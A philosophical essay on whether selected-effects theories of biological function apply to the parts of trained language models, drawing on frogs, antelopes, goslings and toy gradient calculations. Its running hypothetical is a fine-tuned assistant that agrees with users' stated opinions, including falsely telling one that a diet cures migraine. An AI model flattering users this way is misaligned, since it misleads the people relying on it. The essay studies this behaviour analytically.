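# What a trained model's parts are for: loss, next-token prediction, proxies or designers' intent

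## Selected-effects functions and how training might confer them

The selected-effects theory, from the philosophy of biology, holds that a part's function is the past effect that explains why selection kept parts of its kind. Philosophers developed the theory for organs and instincts, and some of them now apply it to artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The notice for Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk on a program that turns words into lists of numbers, reports some success with such networks and cites the philosophers Shea, Buckner and Piccinini.

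Training automatically adjusts the inner parts of a neural network, through many small corrections, until the network does well by some measure. If that history is enough like selection, the parts of a trained model have functions in the same sense that a heart does. But the same history seems to support several answers about what a part is for. It might be there to improve the model's score, to predict the next word, to track some feature that people happened to reward, or to do what the designers intended.

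### Pumping and thumping

A working heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but pumping is its function and the noise is a side effect. The selected-effects theory explains this difference by past selection. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and bred more than those whose hearts pumped badly, while the noise made no difference to survival or breeding. Philosophers say that there was selection *for* pumping, because pumping caused the selection, but only selection *of* things that thump.

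Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical defence of the idea in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he held that X has the function Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Wright meant this to fit tools as well as organs, so he read "does" without a tense, and future effects can count.

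Wright's formula handles broken things poorly. If Z must be a result of X's being there, a heart that cannot pump seems to have no function, when we want to say that it has one and is failing at it. The formula also counts too many things as functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. The current flows through him because he is holding on, and he is holding on because of the current, so by Wright's conditions the function of his grip is to let electricity through him. Wright later conceded the point and required that the effect be a benefit of some kind.

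In her 1991 paper *Functions as Selected Effects*, Karen Neander tied functions to natural selection instead. She defined the function of an item in an organism as whatever items of the same type did in the organism's ancestors that both contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness and caused natural selection to favour the genes that build the item. Inclusive fitness is roughly how many copies of its genes an animal gets into later generations, counting the copies its relatives carry. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helped our ancestors, and genes for building hearts spread as a result. Thumping is not a function of the heart because it neither contributed to fitness nor caused those genes to be favoured.

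The definition doesn't depend on what your own heart can do today, so the theory allows for malfunction, a thing's inability to do what it has the function of doing. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has that function, because earlier pineal glands secreted it and that is why pineal glands exist. Garson, a philosopher of biology who defends a broad version of the theory, compares having a function to being a sibling, since both are facts about history. Whether the part can *perform* its function depends on its present condition.

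Robert Cummins proposed the main rival to the selected-effects account in 1975. It identifies a part's function with its contribution to some activity of the larger system. If the part must currently be able to make that contribution, a part that cannot make it lacks the function and so cannot count as malfunctioning. Some supporters of Cummins's approach accept this and argue that biology needs no notion of malfunction beyond being statistically unusual.

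The selection that gives a trait its function has to be fairly recent. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs natural selection shaped for flight, but no one thinks a penguin's flipper is a malfunctioning wing. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that recent selection determines a trait's function, including selection that only maintains the trait by removing harmful mutations. This matters for trained models too, because most of them go through more than one kind of training.

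### How training changes a model

A language model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are more or less random too.

The first stage, pretraining, uses text that already exists. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the sentence about happy and unhappy families that opens *Anna Karenina*. The model gets everything up to "unhappy in its own" and must give a probability to each possible next token. The actual next word is "way". The loss, the number that training reduces, measures how badly the model did, and in pretraining it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

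loss = −log(p)

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave "way". It is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5, and zero for 1.

The procedure then calculates the slope of the loss for every weight, meaning how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Suppose that p is 0.25 and that a tiny increase in one weight raises p by the same amount. The slope for that weight is then −1/0.25, or −4. The procedure multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.001, and moves the weight in the opposite direction, in this case up by 0.004. It does this to all the weights at once, usually with slopes averaged over many passages, and then repeats the process with fresh text. The whole process is called gradient descent.

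Pretraining produces a model that continues text well but is not yet much use in conversation. The second stage, fine-tuning, adjusts the same weights using different feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used since GPT-3.5. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a single score. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. The loss in this stage is roughly the score with its sign reversed. Goldstein and Levinstein bluntly describe the two stages as training models to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear".

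### Does training count as selection?

Neander's 1991 definition refers to organisms, ancestors and genotypes, and a chatbot has none of these. But philosophers had reasons to broaden the theory long before chatbots existed. People and animals also learn within a lifetime, and a theory limited to genes could not explain what a learned habit is for. Ruth Millikan allowed for the selection of memes, which are ideas or practices that spread by copying. David Papineau appealed to learning, and Fred Dretske to conditioning, which recruits an inner state to control a movement because of what that state indicates.

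Garson goes further and drops the requirement of copying. On his view, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction *or* its differential retention, meaning that it lasted longer than other traits. Neurons do not breed, but some outlast their neighbours because of how they connect. An infant who finds that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a soft one keeps using the piercing cry. Garson's main argument is that the reasons for believing the older theory also support the wider one, since both explain why a trait is there and allow for malfunction, and the wider theory does so without arbitrarily requiring copying.

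Applied to a model, the idea would be that training retained or strengthened some arrangement of weights because it made good outputs more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this outright, calling training a form of artificial selection and saying that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* draws a similar conclusion from the work of Nicholas Shea. He lists learning from feedback, along with natural selection and the persistence of a single organism, among the processes that stabilise a way of behaving and so fix what counts as success for it.

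The main doubt is whether training works enough like natural selection. Natural selection works on variants that exist. Some zebras had stripes that put off biting flies, others did not, and the striped ones left more young. A gradient step calculates a direction of change for a single network and applies it, without building any alternatives for that network to compete with. This is awkward for the selected-effects theory in particular, because the theory explains a part's presence by what earlier parts of its kind *did*, while a gradient describes what a slightly different network *would* do.

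Goldstein and Levinstein reply to a related objection, that mutations are random while changes to weights are not. They think this difference is irrelevant because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right about randomness, but it does not answer the worry that training has no rival variants to select among. An engineer who calculates the best thickness for a beam also has a clear goal, but the beam gets its function from the engineer's purpose, without any selection among beams.

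A better reply looks for the competing variants inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) points out that a large network starts with an abundance of random weights, and treats gradient descent as a force that amplifies the useful patterns among them and diminishes the others. On this view, the variants are real and have real effects. How much a training step strengthens a pattern depends on how that pattern responded to the examples just shown, so a pattern grows partly because of what it has been doing. The LessWrong discussion *Optimisation selective versus predictive* suggests instead that gradient descent picks the winner among all possible small steps. But steps that were never taken are poor candidates for a selection history, because they never had any effects.

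Another reply is that selection does not need a population. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives conditions that a single system can meet: its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles recent ones in how long it lasts. His model, taken from Richard Dawkins and Neander, is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second until they show a given phrase would need about 10^25 years. Someone who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter needs about ten minutes, with one lock and no copies. Arthur counts neural networks among his examples of cumulative selection. Training does resemble it, since a network with a low loss tends to get small corrections and so changes little. Training fits his requirement of *random* variation less well. It draws its passages at random,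 which adds some noise, but the noise is not what gives each step its direction.

Garson's version is stricter than Arthur's, and whether it covers training is unclear. It has to avoid giving functions to rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so hardness explains which rocks are left, yet no one thinks a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson answers that selection needs a population. Critics then raised the case of rocks that grind against each other in a rockfall or a tumbler, and he now requires the population to consist of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects by drawing on common resources.

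It is unclear whether the parts of a network meet that condition. The remaining error is arguably such a resource, because once one part has brought the probability of the right token close to 1, the gradient from that prediction shrinks towards zero and does little to strengthen other parts. It is much harder to say whether the parts are individuals of one type, or even where one part stops and the next begins.

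Millikan's theory, which Roloff defends against Garson in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, offers a way to avoid the whole dispute. A thing with no selection history of its own can inherit a function from whatever produced it. The mechanism that changes a chameleon's skin has the function of matching the background, which helps hide the animal. The particular shade of green it makes today, which perhaps no ancestor ever had, then has the derived function of hiding the animal. By analogy, people keep and copy training procedures because of what the resulting models do, and a part that such a procedure produces could derive its function from that selection. But the part's function would then depend on why people kept the procedure, which is close to the view that designers fix functions.

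The doubt is weakest for fine-tuning, where the model produces different answers, the answers get different scores, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. This is close to the case of the infant and its cry, so anyone who agrees with Dretske or Garson that trial-and-error learning can confer functions has little reason to deny that fine-tuning can too. The case for pretraining is harder to make, and its best support is probably the argument from random starting weights. If training can confer functions, the next question is which ones.

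### An assistant that agrees with its users

A made-up case, simpler than any real model, helps distinguish the candidate functions. A company fine-tunes a chat assistant on human ratings. Its designers want accurate answers, and they use ratings because they expect people to rate accurate answers highly. The raters often do, but they also like to hear that they are right, so when a prompt contains an opinion they tend to prefer answers that agree with it. After fine-tuning, the assistant contains a part that becomes active when the user has stated an opinion and makes agreement more likely.

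The part sits at the start of a chain. A user writes that a certain diet cures migraine, the part becomes active, words of agreement become more probable, the answer agrees, the rater is pleased, the score goes up and the loss goes down. Because this happened many times, the part is still there. Its function could be any of these:

- to make agreement more likely when the prompt contains a stated opinion, which is the nearest thing the part brings about;
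- to lower the loss, which means predicting the next token if the part dates from pretraining, and earning a higher score if it dates from fine-tuning;
- to track what the user really thinks, so that the answer matches it, because matching is what made answers succeed with the raters. Agreement is then a proxy, a feature that went with the wanted result during training but is distinct from it;
- to help the assistant answer accurately, because that is what the designers wanted from it.

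The assistant has just told the user that the diet cures migraine, which is false. Whether the part failed depends on whether it is for accuracy or for making agreement likely, since in the second case it did exactly what it is for.

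## Why a selection history can leave a function undetermined

Two separate problems make it hard to tell from the agreement part's selection history whether it failed the user with migraine. In the co-extension problem, two properties always occurred together during selection, so the history does not seem to show which one selection favoured. In the complex-causal-role problem, selection favoured a part for a chain of effects, each causing the next, so any of them could be considered its function. Philosophers developed both problems using animal examples, and the usual reply to the co-extension problem does not help with the complex-causal-role problem.

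### The frog and the fly

A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past at the right distance and speed. It cannot see the difference between a fly and a pellet of the same size. But most of the small, dark, moving things that ancestral frogs met were flies, so they got food by snapping at them.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who briefly held a selected-effects theory of the mind and then became one of its fiercest critics, asked what the frog's detector is for. He supposed, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies were small, dark, moving things and vice versa. Snapping at flies then benefited frogs exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, because these were the same snaps. The selection history therefore fits a detector for flies and a detector for small, dark, moving things equally well.

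When a pellet flicked past the frog triggers its detector, the detector has gone wrong if it is for flies but worked correctly if it is for small, dark, moving things. Fodor objected to theories that use functions to explain what an inner state represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that if we can describe the function either way, what the frog represents depends on which description we choose, so the theory has not explained it in natural terms.

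Fodor later generalized the complaint in *Against Darwinism*. If flies are also pests, anyone who selects a mechanism that catches flies has selected one that catches pests. But a mechanism selected *for* catching flies is not thereby selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if the flies and the nuisances are the same insects. In his view, the process of selection cannot produce this difference.

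Lawrence Shapiro answered in *Darwin and Disjunction* that evolutionary explanation already depends on descriptions. An inner state counts as solving an animal's problem only under some descriptions, and without them fields such as foraging theory could not state their generalisations. This is a good reason to think biologists need to pick a description, but it doesn't show what makes their pick correct.

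Adding up how much good the detector did under each description does not settle its function, and Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* shows why. Martínez imagines a creature with a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is near, and makes the creature eat it. Most such things are peaches. He sorts every episode into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, gives each kind a value for the creature's fitness, and weights the values by how often each kind happens.

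Suppose, with invented numbers, that the creature eats nine peaches, which benefit it by 5 each, and one orange wooden ball, which harms it by 1. If the mechanism is for detecting peaches, it has nine hits worth 45 in total and a false alarm that subtracts 1, which makes 44. If it is for detecting orange, round things, it has ten hits with an average value of 4.4, which also makes 44. The totals match because the creature eats the same things under either description, even though not every orange, round thing is a peach. In the same way, the total amount by which the agreement part lowered the loss is the same whatever we say the part was detecting.

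### Which property did the work

The usual reply to Fodor is the distinction between selection *for* and selection *of*, which also explains why hearts are for pumping and not for thumping. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, introduced it in 1984 using a toy, which Artiga (2011) describes in detail in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. The toy is a cylinder divided by two layers with holes, which are bigger in the upper layer. Small red, medium blue and large yellow balls go in at the top. After a shake, the red balls are at the bottom, the blue ones in the middle and the yellow ones still at the top.

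All the balls at the bottom are small and red, so there was selection *of* small balls and *of* red balls. But only their size got them through the holes, so there was selection *for* smallness alone. Sober's test is to ask what would have happened to a ball with only one of the two properties. A small ball of another colour would still have reached the bottom, but a large red one would not. Goode and Paul Griffiths applied the same test to the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. A warm, light coat would still have spread through the population, but a heavy coat that kept out no cold would not, so the coat is for warmth.

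This largely answers Fodor. Selection is a causal process, and two properties that always occur together can still have different effects. If one of them had no effect, their overlap doesn't leave the function undetermined. Fodor's example is creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys, which he assumes are the same creatures. Hearts and kidneys do different things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in reply, so they can play different roles in a history of selection.

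In the frog's case, though, both properties played a part in selection, unlike the redness of the balls. Frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, and they kept the detector because those things fed them.

Many philosophers tried to use Sober's test here anyway. They argued that the detector must be for flies, because it would never have evolved if the small, dark, moving things had been pellets. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. Millikan and Shapiro used the same kind of argument to conclude that the detector is for food, since frogs would have had no use for flies that did not nourish them. Goode and Griffiths extended the argument in 1995. If food had not improved the frogs' fitness, selection would have favoured detecting whatever did. By this reasoning every detector in nature is for detecting things that improve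 fitness, which is absurd. The same reasoning would make lowering the loss the function of every part of a trained model, regardless of what the part does.

Goode and Griffiths attributed the problem to levels of explanation. Being warm and being heavy are competing explanations of the coat's spread, but being warm and being good for fitness are not, because the coat improved fitness by being warm. They argued that Sober's test applies only to competing explanations, and concluded that several descriptions of a function can be correct at once, each for a different branch of biology.

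Artiga thinks they drew the wrong lesson. He takes "different levels" to mean something like the relation between being red and being coloured. The test does break down there, because nothing can be red without being coloured, so the two can't be separated even in imagination. But a coat can be warm without being good for fitness, as a warm coat presumably would be in a hot country. Being a fly, being food, and being small, dark and moving can also occur separately, so they are different properties of the same thing rather than different levels.

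His own diagnosis is more convincing. Sober's test changes one property of the balls and keeps everything else fixed, including the result, which is small balls at the bottom. The frog argument changes the result too. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs with their actual detector would have starved, so the argument reaches its verdict only by supposing that frogs had a different detector. It therefore no longer addresses what caused the detector that frogs actually have. Sober's test separates properties that caused the selection from properties that did not, so it cannot decide between the candidates in the frog case, which were all causes.

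Artiga adds that the imagined histories depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose that flies had lacked some protein that frogs need. Whether frogs would then have evolved to hunt other prey depends on whether that prey was poisonous or too fast to catch, which can't affect what a real frog detects today. The same problem arises for trained models. If raters had not liked agreement, training might have produced a part that detected something else they liked, such as a wish for reassurance. Whether it would have done so depends partly on how easily the network could have learned to detect it, which has little to do with what the actual part is for.

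### The antelope's blood

Karen Neander saw that the remaining difficulty is a separate problem, and in 1995 she illustrated it with an example. In a population of antelopes, a gene changes the shape of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new shape lets the antelopes take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Better grazing makes them better nourished, more resistant to disease, more vigorous in escaping predators and more attractive to mates. They are then more likely to survive and breed, so the gene spreads.

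Every link in the chain passes Sober's test. The gene would not have spread for this reason if the new shape had not raised oxygen uptake, if the extra oxygen had not opened the higher ground, or if the grass there had been no better. None of these links is a mere side effect, like the thumping of a heart, so selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of them.

Fodor's version of the frog example depends on two properties always occurring together, but the antelope example doesn't. Some antelopes might have had the new haemoglobin and never climbed, and others might have climbed without it. Finding such cases doesn't settle which link in the causal chain is the haemoglobin's function, because each link contributed to selection through the next.

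If the function is the whole chain, as the theory seems to imply when we simply ask what selection favoured, it can be hard to tell whether a part is faulty. In a lowland zoo, one of these antelopes would take up oxygen as well as ever but never reach the high pasture. If its haemoglobin is for raising oxygen uptake, the haemoglobin is working. This is a mismatch, in which a working part fails to bring its usual benefit because its surroundings differ from those in which selection favoured it. If the haemoglobin is for getting the animal to better grass, it is not doing what it is for. If it is for the whole chain, it is doing some of its job, and it is unclear from the theory whether anything is wrong with it.

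The ancestors of today's frogs had a detector that responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped them catch flies, eat and survive. Neander noticed that the candidates for the detector's function come in an order, which Bergman (2021) sets out in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food, but it does not track food in order to track dark things. Much of the dispute is about which candidate in this order to choose. Neander chooses the first candidate, tracking small, dark, moving things. Millikan looks to a later one, based on what the mechanism that uses the frog's inner signal needs in order to do its own job. According to Bergman, the bare selected-effects theory supports neither choice over the other, because both ends of the order belong to the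 full explanation of why the frog's ancestors did well.

### The chain inside the assistant

The agreement part has a chain of the same kind, from detecting an opinion, through agreeing words and a higher score, to a lower loss. Without any one of these links, training would not have strengthened the part. If it had not responded to opinions, it would have pushed the model towards agreement at random moments. If it had responded to them without affecting the choice of words, the score would not have changed. So the causal reply does not settle whether the part is for favouring agreement or for lowering the loss. The strengthening itself is a poor candidate for the function, because it is the outcome that the function has to explain.

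Some steps in a selection history are the same event described in different ways. In fine-tuning, the loss is roughly the score with its sign reversed, so raising the score is the same thing as lowering the loss. Bergman notes that each link in such a chain can either cause the next or amount to it. The overlap is even clearer in pretraining, where the loss depends only on how likely the model makes the actual next token, so a part that makes that token more likely thereby lowers the loss. A dispute about whether such a part is for predicting the token or for lowering the loss is partly a dispute about how to describe one event.

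The designers' wish for accurate answers is not in the chain, because the part did not cause it. The designers had the wish before the part existed, and it led them to collect ratings and train on them, so it is a cause of the scoring rule. Similarly, rain and good soil made the high pasture rich, which explains why climbing benefited the antelope, but haemoglobin does not cause rain. If the part is for accuracy because the designers wanted accuracy, some other fact has to connect their wish to the part.

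Unlike the designers' wish for accuracy, an accurate answer can be one of the part's effects. When the user was right, agreeing produced an accurate answer, and a rater who recognised this may have scored it higher for that reason. When the user was wrong and the rater didn't notice, agreement raised the score even though the answer was inaccurate. Accuracy is therefore part of the selection history only to the extent that it affected the scores, however much the designers wanted it.

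If a reward model does the scoring, as in OpenAI's recipe, even the raters' pleasure is no longer part of the causal chain. The agreeing answer leads directly to the reward model's score, and the raters, like the designers, are among the causes of the rule.

The causal chain also includes what makes the part active. A user holds an opinion and types words that express it, and the words activate the part. The part could be for detecting the opinion or phrases such as "I'm sure that". Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls this horizontal indeterminacy, because the candidates lie along the causal path that leads to an inner state. His example is a set of dragonfly neurons that respond to small moving targets, which might be for detecting a mosquito or the pattern of light it casts on the eye. He contrasts this with vertical indeterminacy, where the candidates are different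 properties of one thing, such as the mosquito's being small and its being nutritious. The assistant has the vertical kind too, since the same answer can both agree with the user and be correct.

### Two weights and one target

Training differs from natural selection in one helpful way, which is that we can calculate exactly how much it strengthens each weight. A made-up model, far simpler than any real one, has only two weights:

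output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is the strength of a signal that an answer is correct, and x₂ is the strength of a signal that it agrees with the user. The output is how strongly the model favours the answer. The target is 1, meaning the raters approved, and the loss is the squared error, (output − 1)². Both weights start at 0. Suppose every user in the training data happened to be right, so that every approved answer was both correct and in agreement with the user, as in Fodor's coincidence.

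The slope of the loss for each weight is 2 × (output − 1) × the strength of that weight's signal. If both signals always have strength 1, the two slopes are always equal, so the weights for correctness and agreement rise together. They stop at 0.5 each, where the output reaches 1 and the error is zero.

Now let the agreement signal always have strength 2. This could easily happen, since a stated opinion is there in the prompt to be read, while correctness may take knowledge that the model has only faintly. With a step size of 0.05, training goes like this:

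| Step | w₁ (correct) | w₂ (agrees) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| End | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The agreement signal is twice as strong, so its weight gets twice the correction at every step. That weight then multiplies the stronger signal, so agreement supplies 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of the output and correctness supplies 0.2. With this method, a signal's share grows with the square of its strength. Only the strength of the signals inside the model differed, while the raters approved exactly the same answers and the designers wanted the same thing in both versions.

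Then a user makes a false claim about migraine. A false answer that agrees with him has signals of 0 for truth and 2 for agreement, so the model's output is 0.8. An answer that corrects him has signals of 1 and 0, so the output is 0.2. The model strongly favours agreement, although agreement and truth never conflicted in its training.

Both signals caused their weights to grow, so these shares don't show that the model is mostly for agreeing. With only the correctness signal, w₁ would have risen to 1, and with only the agreement signal, w₂ would have risen to 0.5. Either way, the model would have reached the target. By Sober's test, there was therefore selection for responding to each signal, and the 0.8 measures how much each response grew.

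The shares also depend on details that seem to have little to do with purpose, such as the training algorithm and the starting weights. A variant of gradient descent that moves both weights by equal amounts would end with both at one third, and agreement would supply two thirds of the output instead of four fifths. If both signals have strength 1 and the weights happen to start at 1 for correctness and 0 for agreement, the output is right from the beginning, so training changes nothing and correctness supplies all of the output. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 would do equally well on this data. If the raters had also rejected false answers that agreed with the user and approved correct answers that disagreed, the only weights with no error would be 1 for correctness and 0 for agreement.

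Regardless of these details, x₁ is always 0 if the model can't compute whether an answer is correct. The slope for w₁ is then 2 × (output − 1) × 0, which is 0 at every step, so w₁ never changes. The agreement weight rises to 0.5 and produces the whole output, even if every answer in the training data was correct.

Likewise, the frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to whether a thing is nourishing. Selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had, and Neander builds her own solution on this point. Still, the detector stayed in the population partly because it got frogs fed. Similarly, an assistant that cannot compute accuracy may have given thousands of accurate answers by agreeing with users who were right. Those answers may have helped strengthen the part that makes it agree, even though no part of it can have come to respond to accuracy.

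## The view that the function is the most proximal effect

When a part produces a chain of effects, one way to decide what it is for is to choose the nearest effect. Philosophers call the nearest effect *proximal* and the more remote ones *distal*. Neander gave the proximal effect a special role in the 1995 paper that introduced the antelope example. Fagerberg and Garson go further in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, arguing that producing the proximal effect is a part's only function. If they are right and their view extends to neural networks, the assistant's agreement part is for making agreement likely, and its effect on the loss is only a useful consequence.

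### What the heart does by itself

The heart keeps an animal alive by bringing nutrients to cells and removing waste, which it does by circulating blood, which it does by pumping. Neander connected the links of such a chain with the word "by". If a part does one thing by doing another, the second is more proximal. The most proximal activity is the one that the part does not do by means of another activity of its own, which for the heart is pumping.

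The further along the chain an effect is, the more help the heart needs to produce it. The heart can pump more or less unaided. To circulate blood it also needs veins, arteries and enough blood, and to get oxygen to the cells it needs working lungs as well. Fagerberg and Garson conclude that circulating blood is the function of the whole circulatory system. Calling it the function of the heart commits the fallacy of division, which is crediting a part with something true only of the whole.

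Neander's own position in 1995 was milder. She accepted that every effect in the chain is a function, since selection favoured the part for all of them. But a part can then perform one function while failing at another, as when a heart beats strongly but a clot in an artery keeps the blood from circulating. She held that in such cases a part malfunctions only when it cannot perform its most specific function, by which she meant the most proximal one.

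Fagerberg and Garson agree with her about which parts are faulty, but they think the rule solves a problem that need not arise. If the heart's only function is to pump, a heart that beats behind a clot is performing its function. The distal effects still matter on their account, because they explain why selection favoured hearts that pump.

The two positions always agree about whether a part is malfunctioning, but disagree about whether it is strictly true that the heart is for circulating blood. Neander, unlike Fagerberg and Garson, could therefore allow that lowering the loss is one function of the agreement part, though failing to lower it would never in itself make the part faulty.

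### Organs, engines and glow-worms

Fagerberg and Garson's most general argument is that a function is a part's distinctive contribution, so effects that many parts share are not functions. The heart, liver and lungs each contribute something different to keeping an animal alive. If keeping the animal alive were itself a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and lungs, and all three would be for the same thing. The two kidneys can share a function, on their view, because they are items of the same type.

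This shows that a part's function cannot consist only of distal effects, but Neander never claimed that it did. On her view the heart has a distinctive function and some that it shares with other parts. Similarly, a cook and a waiter have different jobs, but both are there to get the customers fed. To rule out shared functions, Fagerberg and Garson need the premise that only a distinctive contribution can be a function, and someone who believes in distal functions has no reason to accept that.

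Their argument from repair, which comes from David Buller, is stronger. Buller's example was a car engine that has stopped. If every component is for making the car go, then every component is failing, including the ones with nothing wrong with them. It would be foolish to replace the crankshaft when the fault is in a timer, and to find the timer a mechanic has to know what each component does on its own. Neander's example was a mammal that cannot conceive because of a blockage in her Fallopian tubes, which carry eggs from the ovaries to the womb. If all of these organs were for pregnancy, her ovaries would be faulty too, and biologists do not say that.

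The repair argument gives a good reason to use proximal effects when looking for faults in organisms or anything else with parts. It doesn't show that distal effects are not functions, because a mechanic can already use Neander's rule to decide where to look. It also doesn't settle which parts are worth changing. A vet who neuters a cat operates on healthy organs, and an engineer who wants accurate answers might remove the agreement part even if it works perfectly.

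The remaining argument starts from the view of many philosophers of medicine that a disease is, or at least involves, a dysfunction. Fagerberg and Garson point out that this is plausible only if functions are proximal. Selection favoured hearts, lungs and livers partly because they helped animals reproduce. If failing to have this distal effect were a dysfunction, every organ of an animal that never found a mate would be diseased.

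Their example is the European glow-worm. Males find females by the light the females give off, and in towns even dim artificial light makes this harder. Matthewson and Griffiths used the case in 2017 to illustrate one of four ways in which things can go wrong for an organism. Fagerberg and Garson read them as calling it a dysfunction, though they concede that the wording is ambiguous. On the proximal view, nothing in the male is faulty. His eyes respond to light as they should, and he fails to find a mate because of the street lamps. He is a case of mismatch, like the antelope in a lowland zoo or someone who watches a frightening film while strapped into an aeroplane seat. The brain's alarm system evolved partly because it helped people run from danger, but being unable to run doesn't make the passenger ill.

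How widely this argument applies depends on the link between dysfunction and disease, and neural networks have no field of medicine that could support it. But the distinction between a broken part and a working part in the wrong surroundings doesn't need that link, and it applies directly to networks.

### The gosling and the porcupine

Jerome Wakefield, known for the theory that mental disorders are harmful dysfunctions, thinks a part can fail at a distal function while performing its proximal one. His example is a newly hatched gosling. One mechanism in its brain forms a lasting image of the first large moving object the gosling sees, normally its mother, and another makes the gosling follow whatever fits the image. In Wakefield's example, the first such object is a porcupine, so the gosling follows the porcupine.

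Wakefield agrees that the imprinting mechanism performed its proximal function, and even that it would have been faulty if it had *not* imprinted on the porcupine. He still thinks something in the gosling is dysfunctional, because the gosling would ignore its mother even if someone put it beside her. The glow-worm is different, because it would presumably find a mate if someone carried it to a dark field.

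Fagerberg and Garson ask which part is supposed to be dysfunctional. It can't be the imprinting mechanism, because it would have worked as well as any other in its normal surroundings, where the mother is the first large moving object. The image is a better candidate, but it has no history of selection of its own. They use Millikan's idea that such a thing gets its function from whatever produced it, as a chameleon's shade of green does. A Polaroid camera is for making a picture of whatever someone points it at, so when someone points it at a sunset, it is for making a picture of that sunset. By the same reasoning, an imprinting mechanism exposed to a porcupine is for making an image of a porcupine, and that image is for making the gosling follow porcupines. The image does this, so it isn't dysfunctional either.

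Wakefield could reply that the image also has the distal function of helping the gosling follow its mother. Fagerberg and Garson answer with the "by" test. A heart performs its distal function, circulating blood, by performing its proximal one, pumping. If following porcupines were the image's proximal function and following the mother its distal one, goslings would likewise sometimes follow their mothers by following porcupines, and they never do.

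This answer works only if we classify the image as a porcupine image. If we classify it as an image of the first large moving object, earlier images of that type led goslings to their mothers, and this one failed to. The "by" test doesn't settle which classification is right. Fagerberg and Garson say they have no settled conviction about the image's function, and their main claim is that Wakefield's verdict is not obvious.

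They also suspect that the porcupine influences our judgement because we expect the gosling to come to harm. If it had imprinted on a kind person who fed and sheltered it, and had lived longer than most geese, we would be less inclined to think that anything in it was broken, although it would ignore its mother just as completely.

The gosling is also the closest animal parallel to the assistant. Fine-tuning worked as usual and left a lasting part that favours agreement with every later user, including those who need to hear that they are wrong. Someone who sides with Wakefield can call this part faulty, while on Fagerberg and Garson's view it is working.

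### Functions that depend on a signal

Garson once thought that something could fail to perform its proximal function without being dysfunctional. His example, in a 2019 book, was an unplugged toaster, which cannot heat its coils, however narrowly we describe its job, but is not broken. He and Fagerberg now answer that the toaster's function is to heat its coils when someone presses the lever and it has power, so an unplugged toaster that stays cold is not failing to perform its function.

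Such a function is a response function, Neander's term for the function of changing state because of a particular kind of cause. A part can fail at a response function in two ways. The cause can occur without the effect, as when a plugged-in toaster stays cold, or the effect can occur without the cause, as when an unplugged toaster heats up. Fagerberg and Garson think that response functions are very common and that overlooking them makes healthy parts look like failures. For example, a uterus that is not carrying a foetus is not failing, because its function is to carry one in response to fertilisation.

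Fagerberg and Garson treat belief in the same way. Suppose someone has an auditory hallucination of people talking behind a closed door and concludes that people are there. The mechanism that forms beliefs has failed if its function is to produce *true* beliefs, but it has worked if its function is to produce the beliefs that best fit the evidence of the senses. In the second case, the fault lies in its input. Fagerberg and Garson prefer this second description.

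A defender of response functions can turn almost any failure into a success by adding another condition to the function. Fagerberg and Garson limit this by accepting that starvation and thirst cause real dysfunctions. But a toaster seems to need electricity as an animal needs food, and it isn't obvious why only the lack of food should cause a dysfunction. Networks mostly avoid this difficulty. An opinion in a prompt is a signal to the agreement part in the ordinary sense, and the part isn't failing if it stays inactive when there is no opinion.

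### The toad and the worm

A response function has a cause as well as an effect, and "proximal" can describe either. In the arguments about hearts and engines, it means the nearest *effect* of a part, while in arguments about perception it usually means the nearest *cause* of an inner state. When a toad sees a worm, the proximal cause of its brain state is a pattern of light on its retina, and the worm is a distal cause. In assigning functions, Neander preferred proximal effects but not proximal causes.

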